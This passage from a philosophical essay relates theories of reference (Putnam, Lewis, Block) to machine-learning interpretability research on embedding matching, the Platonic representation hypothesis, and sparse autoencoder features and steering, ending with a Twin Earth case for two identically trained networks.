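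The same holds for any language of this kind. Since π never maps two objects to the same object, an object belongs to a predicate's original set exactly when the object π maps it to belongs to the new set, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built with "and", "or" and "not" keep theirs too, because they depend only on the simple ones. Sentences with "every" and "some" also keep their truth values, because π rearranges the objects without leaving any out. Putnam extended the argument to truth in other possible worlds by choosing a suitable permutation for each world.

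As Chalmers points out, mental contents can be permuted just as easily, and every representation keeps its inferential role. A thinker who infers "Something spans Strait" from "Bridge spans Strait" moves from one truth to another on either interpretation. Requiring that most of what the thinker accepts is true would exclude Fodor's mismatch case but not permuted interpretations.

### Causes, more theory and eligible referents

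An obvious objection to the permuted interpretation is that the bridge has the right causal connection with people's use of its name, and the loaf does not. Putnam answered that this is "just more theory". If a philosopher adds to the theory that names refer to their causes, the permuted interpretation makes that sentence true too. Under that interpretation, "causes" stands for a different relation, which holds between the loaf and whatever the permutation puts in place of people's uses of "Bridge".

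Chalmers replies that a constraint on reference is theory-internal if it matters only because speakers accept it, and theory-external if it matters simply because it is true. A critic can reinterpret a sentence that states an external constraint, but this does not change the constraint, just as reinterpreting "Fire causes burns" as a truth about bread would not stop fire from causing burns. This reply seems right. If so, Putnam's argument refutes theories on which only the sentences people accept matter to reference, but it does not show that reference is indeterminate.

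David Lewis, in "Putnam's Paradox", agreed that reference needs an external constraint but did not think causation could be one. He thought that causes matter only for some terms, and only because speakers tacitly treat them as relevant. It is part of what people believe about Gödel, for example, that he is responsible for their use of "Gödel". (Block treats the name "Moses" in a similar way.)

Lewis proposed instead that some things and properties are more eligible referents than others because they are more natural. The fundamental properties of physics are perfectly natural, and other properties are less natural the harder they are to define from those. The correct interpretation is the one that best combines naturalness with fit to the speakers' theory. In a large world, a permuted interpretation might apply "is steel" to scattered loaves, clouds and cats that have nothing in common except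 their place in the permutation. That interpretation would fit the theory as well as the one that applies "is steel" to steel, but it would be less natural.

Chalmers objects that Lewis's reasons for treating causation as internal to a speaker's theory apply equally to naturalness. Speakers who learned the facts judged for themselves that "gold" refers to an element and not to a class that also includes fool's gold. They also expect the referent of "mass" to be more natural than that of "weight", and the referent of "Canberra" to be less natural than either.

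Chalmers then asks whether naturalness could override the judgments of informed, reflective speakers. If it could, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and almost everyone would be wrong about where Europe ends. If it could not, naturalness would only decide between referents that fit those judgments equally well. It might even be needed only to fix the reference of the word "natural", because speakers' own preference for natural referents could then fix the rest. Chalmers finds this view odd, and he thinks the same choice arises for a theory that makes causation an external constraint.

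Lewis assumes that each term comes with a theory, but something must associate the term with its theory. Chalmers suggests that the term's inferential role does this, whether or not anyone has beliefs about inferential roles. Inferential role could then itself be an external constraint, which would help Block, because his rule of reference would not be just more theory. A few basic representations would still need to get their referents in some other way.

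In the three-object world, fixing what one predicate refers to can settle what some or all of the names refer to. If perception ties "is edible" to edible things, "Loaf" must refer to the loaf, but "Bridge" and "Strait" could still swap referents if the meanings of "spans" and "is steel" changed to match. If perception instead ties "spans" to spanning, all three names must have their ordinary referents, because only the bridge spans anything and only the strait lies under it.

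### Matching by similarity alone

Researchers who compare networks also hold a relation fixed, namely similarity between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces for a text or an image. Two models usually give unrelated numbers for the same sentence because each has its own axes, but researchers can compare how similar two items' embeddings are within each model. They usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

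Suppose that a language model embeds the words "bridge", "ferry" and "loaf", and a vision model embeds three groups of photographs. Group A shows bridges, B shows ferries and C shows loaves, but the researcher does not know this. In one case, the three pairwise similarities within each model all differ from one another. In the other, bridges and ferries are equally similar to loaves.

| Pair | Uneven arrangement | Symmetric arrangement |
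|---|---|---|
| bridge–ferry | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| ferry–loaf | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| bridge–loaf | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A–B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B–C | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A–C | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For each way of assigning words to groups, the researcher takes the difference between each pair of corresponding similarities, squares it and adds up the results. The correct assignment in the uneven arrangement gives (0.7 − 0.6)² + (0.3 − 0.3)² + (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.02. All six assignments compare as follows:

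| A, B, C | Error, uneven | Error, symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| bridge, ferry, loaf | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| ferry, bridge, loaf | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| loaf, ferry, bridge | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| ferry, loaf, bridge | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| loaf, bridge, ferry | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| bridge, loaf, ferry | 0.50 | 0.41 |

In the uneven arrangement, the correct assignment has the smallest error. In the symmetric arrangement, two assignments tie, and measuring the same similarities more precisely would not separate them. The researcher would have to add an item, such as engines, whose similarity to bridges differs from its similarity to ferries.

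Unlike Putnam, the researcher cannot make a bad assignment fit by choosing a new relation to go with it, because the similarities between items in each model are fixed before the search begins.

### Tests without paired data

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated embeddings from one text model's space into another's without pairing two embeddings of the same text. They embedded two separate sets of a million passages, each with a different model. They trained a translator, vec2vec, which passes embeddings through a shared intermediate space. They also trained a second network to distinguish translations from real embeddings, and rewarded the translator when that network classified its translations as real. Training penalised the translator if translating an embedding to the other space and back changed it, or if translation altered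 the similarities between embeddings.

To test each translated embedding, Jha and colleagues ranked 8,192 real embeddings in the target space by how close they were to the translated one. Across 20 directions of translation among five text models, the correct embedding ranked first 82% to 100% of the time. Three of the models share a base model, BERT, and their embeddings matched each other 99% or 100% of the time even without translation. Between models with different bases, untranslated embeddings almost never matched, but vec2vec's translations matched at least 82% of the time.

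When Jha and colleagues removed one translator's penalty for altering similarities, its accuracy fell from 91% to zero. Removing the round-trip penalty instead had the same effect, so the method does not rely on similarities alone. The method worked less well with CLIP, a model that learns from images as well as text. Translations to or from CLIP were between zero and 72% accurate, although the test items were all texts.

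*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) presents a simpler method that relies more on similarity structure. Dar groups the embeddings in each space into clusters and matches the cluster centres by their pairwise similarities, much as in the example. A single round of matching is unreliable, so Dar combines several. Dar then uses the matched centres to pair other embeddings approximately, and fits a map close to a rotation from one space to the other. According to Dar, the method equals or beats vec2vec with 60,000 samples instead of 2 million.

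Text models may agree because they learn from similar text. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried the harder task of matching images to words. For each class, such as cats or aeroplanes, they averaged the embeddings of many photographs and, separately, those of several phrases for the class name. They then searched for the way of pairing the image averages with the phrase averages that best preserved the distances between classes.

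Ten classes can be matched to ten names in 3,628,800 ways, and a random matching gets 10% of the classes right on average. Most of the vision models that Schnaus and colleagues tested did better than chance. The best, DINOv2, reached 80% on one set of ten classes and 100% on another, paired with a different language model each time. DINOv2 learns from images without labels or captions, so its success is stronger evidence that internal structure alone can pick out referents than the success of CLIP, which learns from captions. In a further test, a program sorted unlabelled photographs into ten clusters, which the researchers matched to the ten class names. The best combination of models classified 51% of the photographs correctly.

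Accuracy fell as the number of classes grew. For the larger tests, Schnaus and colleagues used the true pairing to select classes that the two models represented similarly, so the good results with up to about 40 classes may not hold for classes chosen at random. They also mention symmetry as an obstacle, and doubt that abstract concepts such as freedom of speech would match without supervision.

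### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues gave a general reason to expect such matches. The Platonic representation hypothesis, as they called it, is that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. They tested it on 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. For each item they found the ten nearest neighbours among the images and the ten nearest among the captions, and counted how many items appeared in both sets. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

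Other researchers have since questioned both the measurements and their interpretation. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that large networks can seem to agree by chance. Some similarity scores rise with the length of the embeddings. Researchers also usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, so deeper networks have more chances of a high one. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times to find the score *c* that unrelated items would exceed only about 5% of the time. They then replaced each observed score *s* with

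$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - c}{1 - c},\ 0\right)$$

If *s* is 0.30 and *c* is 0.20, for example, the calibrated score is 0.125. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration on a measure that uses all the similarities at once. It stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement.

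In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues replied that this comparison mixes up two questions, because the nearest-neighbour measure ignores exact distances and the overall measures do not. They built the shortest network of links connecting all the items in each space, then counted the links the two spaces shared. This overall measure also ignores exact distances, and after calibration it too generally rose with model size.

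You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the spaces. At one setting, a 10% difference cut a link's weight to about 0.39. The scores fell to 39% of their original value for neighbours and 35% for the overall network. Some fall was inevitable, but the scores' increase with model size also weakened as the requirement for matching lengths became stricter.

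Matching by links without their lengths leaves more assignments possible. In the uneven arrangement above, the shortest network joins "bridge" to "ferry" and "ferry" to "loaf", and it joins A to B and B to C. From these links alone, we can tell that B is "ferry", but not whether A or C is "bridge".

A more serious objection, from Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) in *Back into Plato's Cave*, is that 1,024 items are too few. In a small collection, two models may agree on an item's neighbours only because nothing closer is available. With millions of items, a vision model may match a photo of a car to one taken from the same angle, while a language model matches the photo's caption to one about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between models of the same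 kind, such as two vision models, held up when they enlarged the collection in the same way.

The overlap between images and text did stay stable as the collection grew when the neighbourhood was kept at 1% of its items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently. They think this also explains the result of Gröger and colleagues, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 items reveal only broad categories. The results of You and colleagues are open to the same objection, because they used the same 1,024 items.

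Even perfect agreement between models would not settle what their representations converge on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on an answer. According to Huh and colleagues, a model's embeddings reflect how much more often two events occur together than chance would predict. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models of different kinds share structure, but objects that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. A defender of Huh and colleagues could answer that the models converge on an accurate representation of the distribution. That still would not determine which events the representation is about, since different events could have the same pattern of co-occurrence.

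*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that correlation measures cannot show whether a representation stands for dogs alone or for both dogs and foxes. It recommends studying how a system uses its representations in tasks.

### From a match to a referent

A match between two models shows that they arrange their items in similar ways. Permuting the referents of both models in the same way would leave every similarity, and therefore the match, unchanged. On Twin Earth, photographs of lakes full of XYZ would match text about XYZ just as well as photographs of lakes full of water match text about water on Earth.

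Matching can still extend reference from one model to another. Light from real bridges produced the photographs in group A, which is a reason to think that the vision model's embeddings of those photographs represent bridges. If they do, we can treat the match as evidence that the language model's embedding of "bridge" represents bridges too. But this evidence depends partly on how the camera produced the photographs, not on similarity structure alone. Rhee (2026) reports in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly conclude that, in language models, relations among words are not enough to connect any of them to the world.

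Matching also depends on which candidates the researchers supply. Schnaus and colleagues gave their program the ten classes, so it only had to decide which went with which. Jha and colleagues gave vec2vec no list of possible matches, but they gave it a large sample of embeddings from the target space and knew that both models had embedded English text. Both tests therefore began with a narrower range of candidates than everything in the world that a representation might stand for.

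In the best tests with ten supplied classes, similarity structure singled out the correct assignment from more than 3.6 million possibilities. This supports Piantadosi and Hill against a critic who thinks that a model trained on text cannot distinguish the place of bridges from that of bread. It does not answer Newman's objection, because the vision model supplied the relation to be matched.

The label "Golden Gate Bridge" is also more specific than any of these ten classes. If models of images and text share only broad categories, matching them might distinguish bridges from loaves but not one suspension bridge from another. Two suspension bridges could then be almost as interchangeable as the bridge and the ferry in the symmetric arrangement. Text contains items that would distinguish the two bridges, such as "San Francisco", but these help only if the vision model also relates them differently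 to each bridge.

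## How the internal role of a feature is measured, and how stable it is

Researchers can match two models using only the similarities between items. To label a single feature, they also measure what activates it and what its activity changes. These measurements stop at the model's boundary, so the role they describe is short-armed. Block could describe such roles only in outline, because nobody can adjust one concept in a person's head and observe the effects. Researchers can do this with a feature in a network, but it is less clear that the features they find are the right units to study.

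### From activating inputs to a label

An autoencoder can have millions of features, so researchers usually leave the labelling to another model. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of texts or images, and collect the ones on which the feature is most active.
2. Show these examples to a model, known as the explainer, and ask it to describe what they have in common.
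3. Use the description to predict where the feature will be active in new examples, and compare the predictions with the actual activations.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) applies these steps to images. The researchers trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on the vision components of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, two models that take images as well as text. A vision component divides an image into patches, and a feature may be active on only some of them. The researchers averaged each feature's activation over the patches of an image and gave the explainer the five images with the highest averages.

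A separate program marked the patches that fitted each label in images set aside for testing. The label's score is the number of patches that were both marked by the program and active for the feature, divided by the number that were either. If a feature is active on 10 patches and the program marks 12, with 6 in common, the score is 6 / (10 + 12 − 6) = 0.375. The labels for Gemma averaged about 0.2, which is low, though the marking program may have caused some of the errors. In another test, an image generator produced pictures from each label. For Gemma, these pictures activated the feature more strongly than a random photograph 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure rose to 79% when the explainer had seen a heat map of the active regions instead of images with the inactive regions covered.

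An explainer may base a feature's label on more than the inputs that activate it. In a 2023 Anthropic study, according to Grindrod, the explainer received passages that activated a feature to various degrees and the tokens that the feature made more or less likely. For a feature that is active on forms of "grow", the explanation mentioned that "louder", "rapidly" and "exponentially" became more likely. Such a label mixes input role and output role, and a good score for predicting activations confirms only the part about inputs.

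### Testing what a feature does

The quickest test of output role is a calculation. A language model finishes by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, and a higher score makes the token more probable. The score for token *t* is the product of the final activations with a vector **u**ₜ that belongs to the token. Adding feature *i* to those activations at strength *s* therefore changes the score by

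$$s\,(\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)$$

The bread unit in the toy layer described earlier has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the toy layer is the last one, "oven" has the vector (0.2, 0.6) and "toll" has the vector (0.8, −0.6). At strength 5, the bread unit raises the score of "oven" by 3 and doesn't change the score of "toll". The odds of one token against another grow exponentially with the difference in their scores, so the odds of "oven" against "toll" become about 20 times higher.

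For a feature in an earlier layer, this calculation ignores what the later layers do with the direction. Steering includes their effect, because the rest of the model runs as usual after researchers change the activations. The two tests can give different words. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (Arad et al., 2025) shows examples from the language model Gemma 2 2B in which the tokens the calculation ranks highest do not appear directly in the steered text.

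### From Dallas to Austin

Steering shows how a feature affects the final output but not the steps in between. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced those steps with attribution graphs. They used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that takes the activations entering one part of a layer and reconstructs those leaving it. In their version, a single set of features covers the whole model, and each feature can contribute to the activations at its own layer and at later ones. The attribution graph for a prompt has an arrow from each active feature to the later features and output tokens it influences.

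Grindrod describes the graph for a prompt like "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is". The model activates a feature for capitals and one for states, then one for Texas, which makes "Austin" more likely as the next word. The word "Texas" does not appear in the prompt, so the model's processing must have activated that feature. A list of passages that mention Texas might give the feature the right label without revealing this part of its input role.

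The size of an arrow is the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second. If the Texas feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.8 to the score of "Austin", it contributes 2.4 to that score. Suppressing the feature should lower the score by that amount, unless other parts of the model compensate. Researchers need to test this on the model itself, because the graph describes the transcoder's approximation of the model.

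Of these measurements, attribution graphs come closest to conceptual role as Block describes it. The Texas feature links Dallas to Austin, much as a belief about Texas would in a person who worked out the answer. But a feature for anything associated with Texas might also promote "Austin". Researchers could tell the two apart by changing the prompt to ask for the state's largest city. A feature that stood for the state should then help to produce "Houston", while one that merely promoted Texan words might still promote "Austin".

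### Reading with one vector and writing with another

Researchers use a feature's encoder weights, **w**ᵢ, when they collect activating examples and its decoder direction, **d**ᵢ, when they steer. These are separate vectors, so the two roles can differ.

In the toy layer, the bridge unit reads the activations with the weights (1, −1) and writes along the direction (1, 0). Text about bread produces the activations (3, 4). If the unit also read with (1, 0), it would wrongly activate at strength 3 on this text. Reading with (1, −1) gives 3 − 4 = −1, which the encoder replaces with zero, so the unit stays inactive.

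Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, analyse how features affect one another when a feature's encoder vector **w** and its direction **d** can differ. The product **w**ᵢ · **d**ⱼ measures how adding feature *j*'s direction to the activations affects feature *i*'s encoder. In the toy layer, adding one unit of the tax-law direction lowers the bridge unit's reading by 1, but adding one unit of the bridge direction lowers the tax-law unit's reading by 2. The two directions are at right angles, so comparing them alone would suggest no interaction. In experiments on the language model Pythia-160M, they found that autoencoders with more constrained encoders reduced the overlap between features that were active together, and did so more than autoencoders with freer encoders.

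Training keeps the vectors related, because **d**ᵢ has to help reconstruct the activations on the inputs where **w**ᵢ makes the feature active. But training optimizes for accurate reconstruction at one layer and doesn't constrain what later layers do with the direction, so the two roles could differ even if the vectors were identical.

### How far the two roles agree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared labels based on inputs with labels based on the tokens that each feature promotes. People judged both labels for each of 100 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2. The labels were similar in 41% of cases. Combining them gave a broader description in another 23% and a more accurate one in a further 23%.

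These figures probably understate the disagreement, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues included only labels that had passed a test of each role. In the output test, a judge model had to pick the right set of texts from three, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. A feature whose effect on the output was hard to describe would probably have failed this test.

The two labels can also differ without the kind of mismatch that worries critics of two-factor theories. A feature that is active on "once upon a" and promotes "time" has two descriptions with no word in common, but its output suits its input. Conceptual roles usually lead from one content to another. A feature like the imagined bridge feature that promoted talk of yeast would have the worrying kind of mismatch.

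Arad and colleagues gave each feature in Gemma 2 2B and 9B an input score and an output score. Most features scored near zero on at least one of them, so a feature was usually recognisable by what activated it or by what it did, but not by both. The Golden Gate Bridge feature may therefore be unusual in that its two roles agree. However, a low output score shows only that the test found no clear effect. A feature might still have an important effect that is hard to describe briefly, such as changing how later layers treat a clause.

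The difference between input and output matters for controlling a model. Earlier researchers had found sparse autoencoders relatively poor at steering, which Arad and colleagues attribute partly to the choice of features. They removed the features with low output scores and tested the rest on the 9B model, measuring whether the text contained the intended concept, was fluent and followed the instructions. At layer 31, steering with the remaining features outperformed every other method that changes a model's representations. At layer 20, it reached 90.7% of the best method's score.

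*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports a related problem with choosing features by their statistical importance for a task. Across three tasks, steering with more of the top-ranked features did not consistently work better. Past a certain number, features with little effect or the opposite effect outweighed the useful ones. The paper treats this as indirect evidence that rank poorly predicts a feature's effect, because features may also behave differently together than alone.

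Ferrando and colleagues used steering to label features. They gave the vision component a blank white image, added one feature's direction at every position and prompted the language model to describe the image. They never gave the model an image that activated the feature, so the label depended entirely on the feature's output role. Random vectors of the same length produced much worse labels.

They then scored the steering labels by how well they predicted inputs. In 68% of cases for Gemma and 66% for InternVL3, a picture generated from a steering label activated the right feature more strongly than a random photograph did. Labels from activating images did better, at 72% to 79%, and labels from steering and activating images together did best, at 79% to 84%. A description of what a feature does therefore gives some information, though quite limited, about what activates it, so the two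 roles are not independent in these models.

Steering can also correct a label that relies too heavily on which things appear together in photographs. For one feature, the activating images led to the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". The steering label described thin, intertwined branches with dark berries and did not mention a bird. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features whose scores differed most between the two methods. For Gemma, the labels from heat maps named an animal in 125 cases where steering had suggested a background. Covering the inactive regions reduced this number to 23. These counts include only errors in one direction, so they do not measure how often steering is wrong.

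The steering label also depends on the language model that gives the description. Larger versions of Gemma, with 27 billion parameters instead of 4 billion, gave better labels. This may be because they are better at putting things into words, but they may also use the visual features differently, in which case the same visual feature would have a different output role in each version.

### Whether another autoencoder would find the same features

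So far, we have assumed that a feature is there to be measured. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained autoencoders on the same activations from the same model, varying only the random initial weights. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features and were trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were common to different runs. The standard type of autoencoder was more stable than a newer type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

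Changing the size of the autoencoder also changes the features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any size gives a canonical set, one that is unique, complete and made of features that do not divide into simpler ones. They copied features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. A feature that improved the reconstruction had added information the smaller autoencoder lacked, while one that made it worse had duplicated information already there.

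Many features of larger autoencoders had no counterpart in smaller ones. For example, an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but another with 768 features did not. The smaller set was incomplete, because the smaller autoencoder's average error rose from 2.70 when the phrase feature was inactive to 3.29 when it was active, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

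Larger sets have the opposite fault, because combining features can lower the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, and that blue and square have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. Six features are enough to represent every coloured shape, but a blue square activates two of them at strength 1, for a total of 2. A single feature for blue squares could point halfway between the two directions and rebuild the same activations at strength 1.41. An autoencoder with room for nine features can therefore lower its penalty by learning one feature for each combination of colour and shape, without representing anything new.

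To look for features that combine simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It approximated each of the 49,152 directions with about four of 2,304 simpler ones, and accounted for 55% of the variance. The feature for Albert Einstein divided into parts labelled as science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given the labels of a feature's parts, another model identified the feature from five candidates 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The study covered only two language models and did not include autoencoders as large as Anthropic's.

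Decomposing the Einstein feature into parts shows how the model's directions overlap. It would take further evidence to show that the feature refers to Einstein through this overlap, by the description "whoever is a famous German scientist whose name starts with E". A direction can have parts without its content having corresponding parts, just as the name "Einstein" contains the German word for "one", which plays no role in picking out the physicist.

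A related fault, feature absorption, can make a feature's label too broad. In Grindrod's example, an autoencoder could have one feature for women's names and another for the name "Lily", but both would then be active whenever "Lily" appeared. It can reduce how many features are active by learning a feature for women's names other than "Lily". An explainer given only the strongest examples would probably still label this feature "women's names". That label would be wrong for "Lily", which was left out only to reduce activity and not because of anything to do with women or names.

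Williams and colleagues deny that researchers need a single correct decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which level is the real one, and different ways of dividing a network may also suit different purposes. This policy is sensible for controlling a model's output but less satisfactory for determining what a feature refers to, because the answer should not depend on the size of autoencoder the researcher chose. A pluralist could reply that the combined feature and its parts all represent something, as a sentence and its words do.

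The language model does not change when researchers train a new autoencoder on it. Any direction in its activations, at a given strength, has a definite effect on later layers, whether or not an autoencoder has picked it out. So the instability is in which directions count as units and when each counts as active. A two-factor theorist who wants to pair each unit with a referent must settle both questions before asking whether a unit's role and referent match.

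### Evidence that common features are stable

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that the instability has been exaggerated. They assume that every text's representation is an exact sum of a few directions, called atoms, from a fixed list. If the texts combine atoms in enough different ways, the list is the only efficient one. Any shorter list that described every representation exactly would need at least twice as many directions for some texts. The theorem shows only that real models' atoms would be unique if they had any, not that they have any.

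The theory also predicts what an autoencoder that is too small for the whole list should find. Let *pᵢ* be the share of texts in which atom *i* is active, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the *m* most common. An autoencoder with *m* features that is close enough to optimal recovers atom *i* if

$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

where *C* is a constant that the theorem does not specify. Suppose there are five atoms, active in 40%, 30%, 20%, 6% and 4% of texts, and that *C* is 2. With two features, the omitted shares add up to 30%, so only an atom active in at least 60% of texts would be certain to appear. With three, the omitted shares add up to 10%, and the three most common atoms all qualify. Larger autoencoders should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones.

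Peng and colleagues tested how stable features are in two embedding models, one from Google and one based on Llama, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the autoencoders with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger one. When they trained the autoencoders on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of the directions still matched. With principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for finding directions, the share that matched never exceeded 15%.

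They also found that some losses were temporary. In an autoencoder with 512 features, one feature was active on 96% of the inputs beginning with "ab" and on most others beginning with "a". With 2,048 features, the closest equivalent was active on only 24% of the "ab" inputs, because a separate feature was active on the rest instead. The general feature reappeared in still larger autoencoders. The loss disappeared when the researchers let the smaller autoencoders use as many features at once as the largest did, so it may have resulted from too strict a limit on that number.

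These results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose. Peng and colleagues followed features from fairly small autoencoders, where features tend to be common, and found that more common features were more likely to persist. Paulo and Belrose compared large autoencoders, which include many rare features. The models also differed, since an embedding model does not generate text. A feature for one landmark in an autoencoder with 34 million features is presumably one of the rarer ones, so there is less reason to expect it to be stable.

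*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) raises a different doubt, that a feature may seem to be connected with something only by chance. Anyone who checks thousands of features against a list of positive and negative film reviews will find some that fit. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features from one layer of the small model Pythia-70M and made an artificial copy of each. The copies had the same correlations with one another as the originals but were generated without using the reviews' ratings. A feature passed if it was more useful than its copy for predicting the ratings by a margin set so that no more than about 10% of the features that passed should be false discoveries.

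About a quarter of the features (129) passed this test. Enkhbayar concludes that the remaining 75% represent noise or spurious correlations, but a feature could fail without being either. For example, one that reliably marked references to bridges would fail because bridges have little to do with whether a film review is positive. The test guards well against false claims that a feature is about a particular subject, though even a feature that passes may only correlate with that subject. To show that the model uses the feature, researchers would still have to change the feature and observe the effect.

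### Whether features are the parts of word meanings

If stable features exist, they might be the basic parts from which language models build the meanings of words. Grindrod calls this the feature composition view. On this view, the meaning of "king" combines features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. In a sentence about a toy lion, the model would remove *ferocious* from the usual features of "lion" and add *cuddly*. The view resembles one that Fodor proposed with Jerrold Katz in 1963 and later gave up.

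Grindrod and colleagues had argued earlier that language models suggest a form of holism, in which a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words. They pointed out that the models place words with similar meanings close together, and that researchers often compare two models by checking whether a word has the same nearest neighbours in each. (The relations here are similarities, not the inferences in Fodor and LePore's inconsistent triad.) The composition view instead explains the closeness of "king" and "prince" by the features they share.

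Supporters of the composition view can point out that many features are easy to label and that adding features together rebuilds a model's activations. They also have new answers to old objections. Philosophers have found few convincing definitions of words, but they usually assumed that a meaning either contains a part or doesn't. Features have strengths, so a meaning could contain a part to some degree. Researchers can also find features by training on large amounts of text instead of relying on their own intuitions.

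Grindrod tested the view on the word "growing" in a sentence near the start of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator finds himself growing grim about the mouth. He used features from a single-layer language model and chose a simple case in which only four of them made a noticeable contribution.

| Feature label | Activation, as a percentage of the feature's maximum |
|---|---|
| "grow"/"grown" | 45.44 |
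| Words predicting "me", "myself" or "I" | 15.02 |
| Word endings with "-ing" | 12.43 |
| Physical or human-body-related verbs | 8.29 |

The last feature fits the sentence better than its label does. The label suggests a physical action, which growing grim is not. But when Grindrod checked the examples that activated the feature most, he found verbs that apply to parts of the body, as in "his knees flexed", and the narrator's sentence mentions his mouth. The four features therefore describe quite well how "growing" is used in the sentence. They do not break down its meaning, because the feature for "grow" supplies nearly all of it and the others add grammar and context.

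Grindrod compares this with a problem that Fodor raised about "red". If its meaning contained *coloured* as a part, removing that part should leave something over, but whatever is left seems to pick out red things by itself. The labels of other features don't look like basic meanings either. A random sample from Gemma Scope included labels for references to air conditioning systems, a keyword used in computer code, and information about pilots' credentials. Larger autoencoders can have more features than the language has words, so they don't have to find a small stock of basic meanings.

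A defender could object that a one-layer model is a poor test and that better autoencoders may find simpler parts. The features that Peng and colleagues studied do form hierarchies, such as one from music to jazz to John Coltrane, but their atoms need not be basic meanings. A feature for John Coltrane may be a stable unit of a model's representations, but it is no more a part of other words' meanings than his name is.

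Grindrod concludes that features belong in the same network of similarities as words. One difficulty is that features are directions in a continuous space, where there is always a third direction between any two, so the network might need infinitely many members. He replies that most of the directions in between would not mean anything. For example, Anthropic's features for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall are close together, but there is no reason to expect a meaningful feature halfway between them.

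The "growing" example is good evidence against the composition view of that word, but it does not by itself support holism. It fits Fodor's later atomism at least as well, since an atomist would expect a feature for "grow" with no simpler parts. Grindrod notes that autoencoders produce a flat list of features, with labels that give little information about how the features are related. Similar features do lie close together, but that does not settle the matter either. Towns on a map also have distances between them, even though each town's location does not depend on the others. An atomist can accept every measured similarity and still hold that each feature gets its meaning separately, so a holist has to show that the similarities help determine what a feature means.

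## What could tie a feature to something in the world

If a feature refers to something outside the model, something besides its internal role must connect the two. Philosophers have proposed that the connection depends on the people who wrote the training text, on a function the feature acquired in training, or on cameras and other instruments. Others deny that any connection exists. Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, with networks in place of people, is a useful test of these proposals.

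### Two networks with the same weights

Suppose engineers on Earth and Twin Earth each train a language model on text written before anyone knew the chemistry of water. By coincidence, the two sets of text are identical, although where writers on Earth referred to H₂O, those on Twin Earth referred to XYZ. Both teams also use the same model design, random starting weights and order of text.

Training is a long calculation, so the same starting point always leads to the same result. If *D* is the text, *s* is the starting weights and other settings, and *T* is the whole procedure, the final weights are

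$$W = T(D, s)$$

Both *D* and *s* are the same on the two planets, so *W* is too. Activations, steered outputs and attribution graphs are calculated from *W* and an input. Each network therefore has a feature that is active on passages about lakes, rain and drinking, and an explainer would label both features "water".

As with the imagined copy of Claude 3 Sonnet on Twin Earth, no test of the weights could tell the networks apart, however good interpretability research becomes. Inspection can distinguish a network's "water" feature from its "bread" feature, because the two play different roles. But if the two networks' "water" features have different referents, the difference must come from the networks' histories or surroundings.

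### Inheriting reference from the training text

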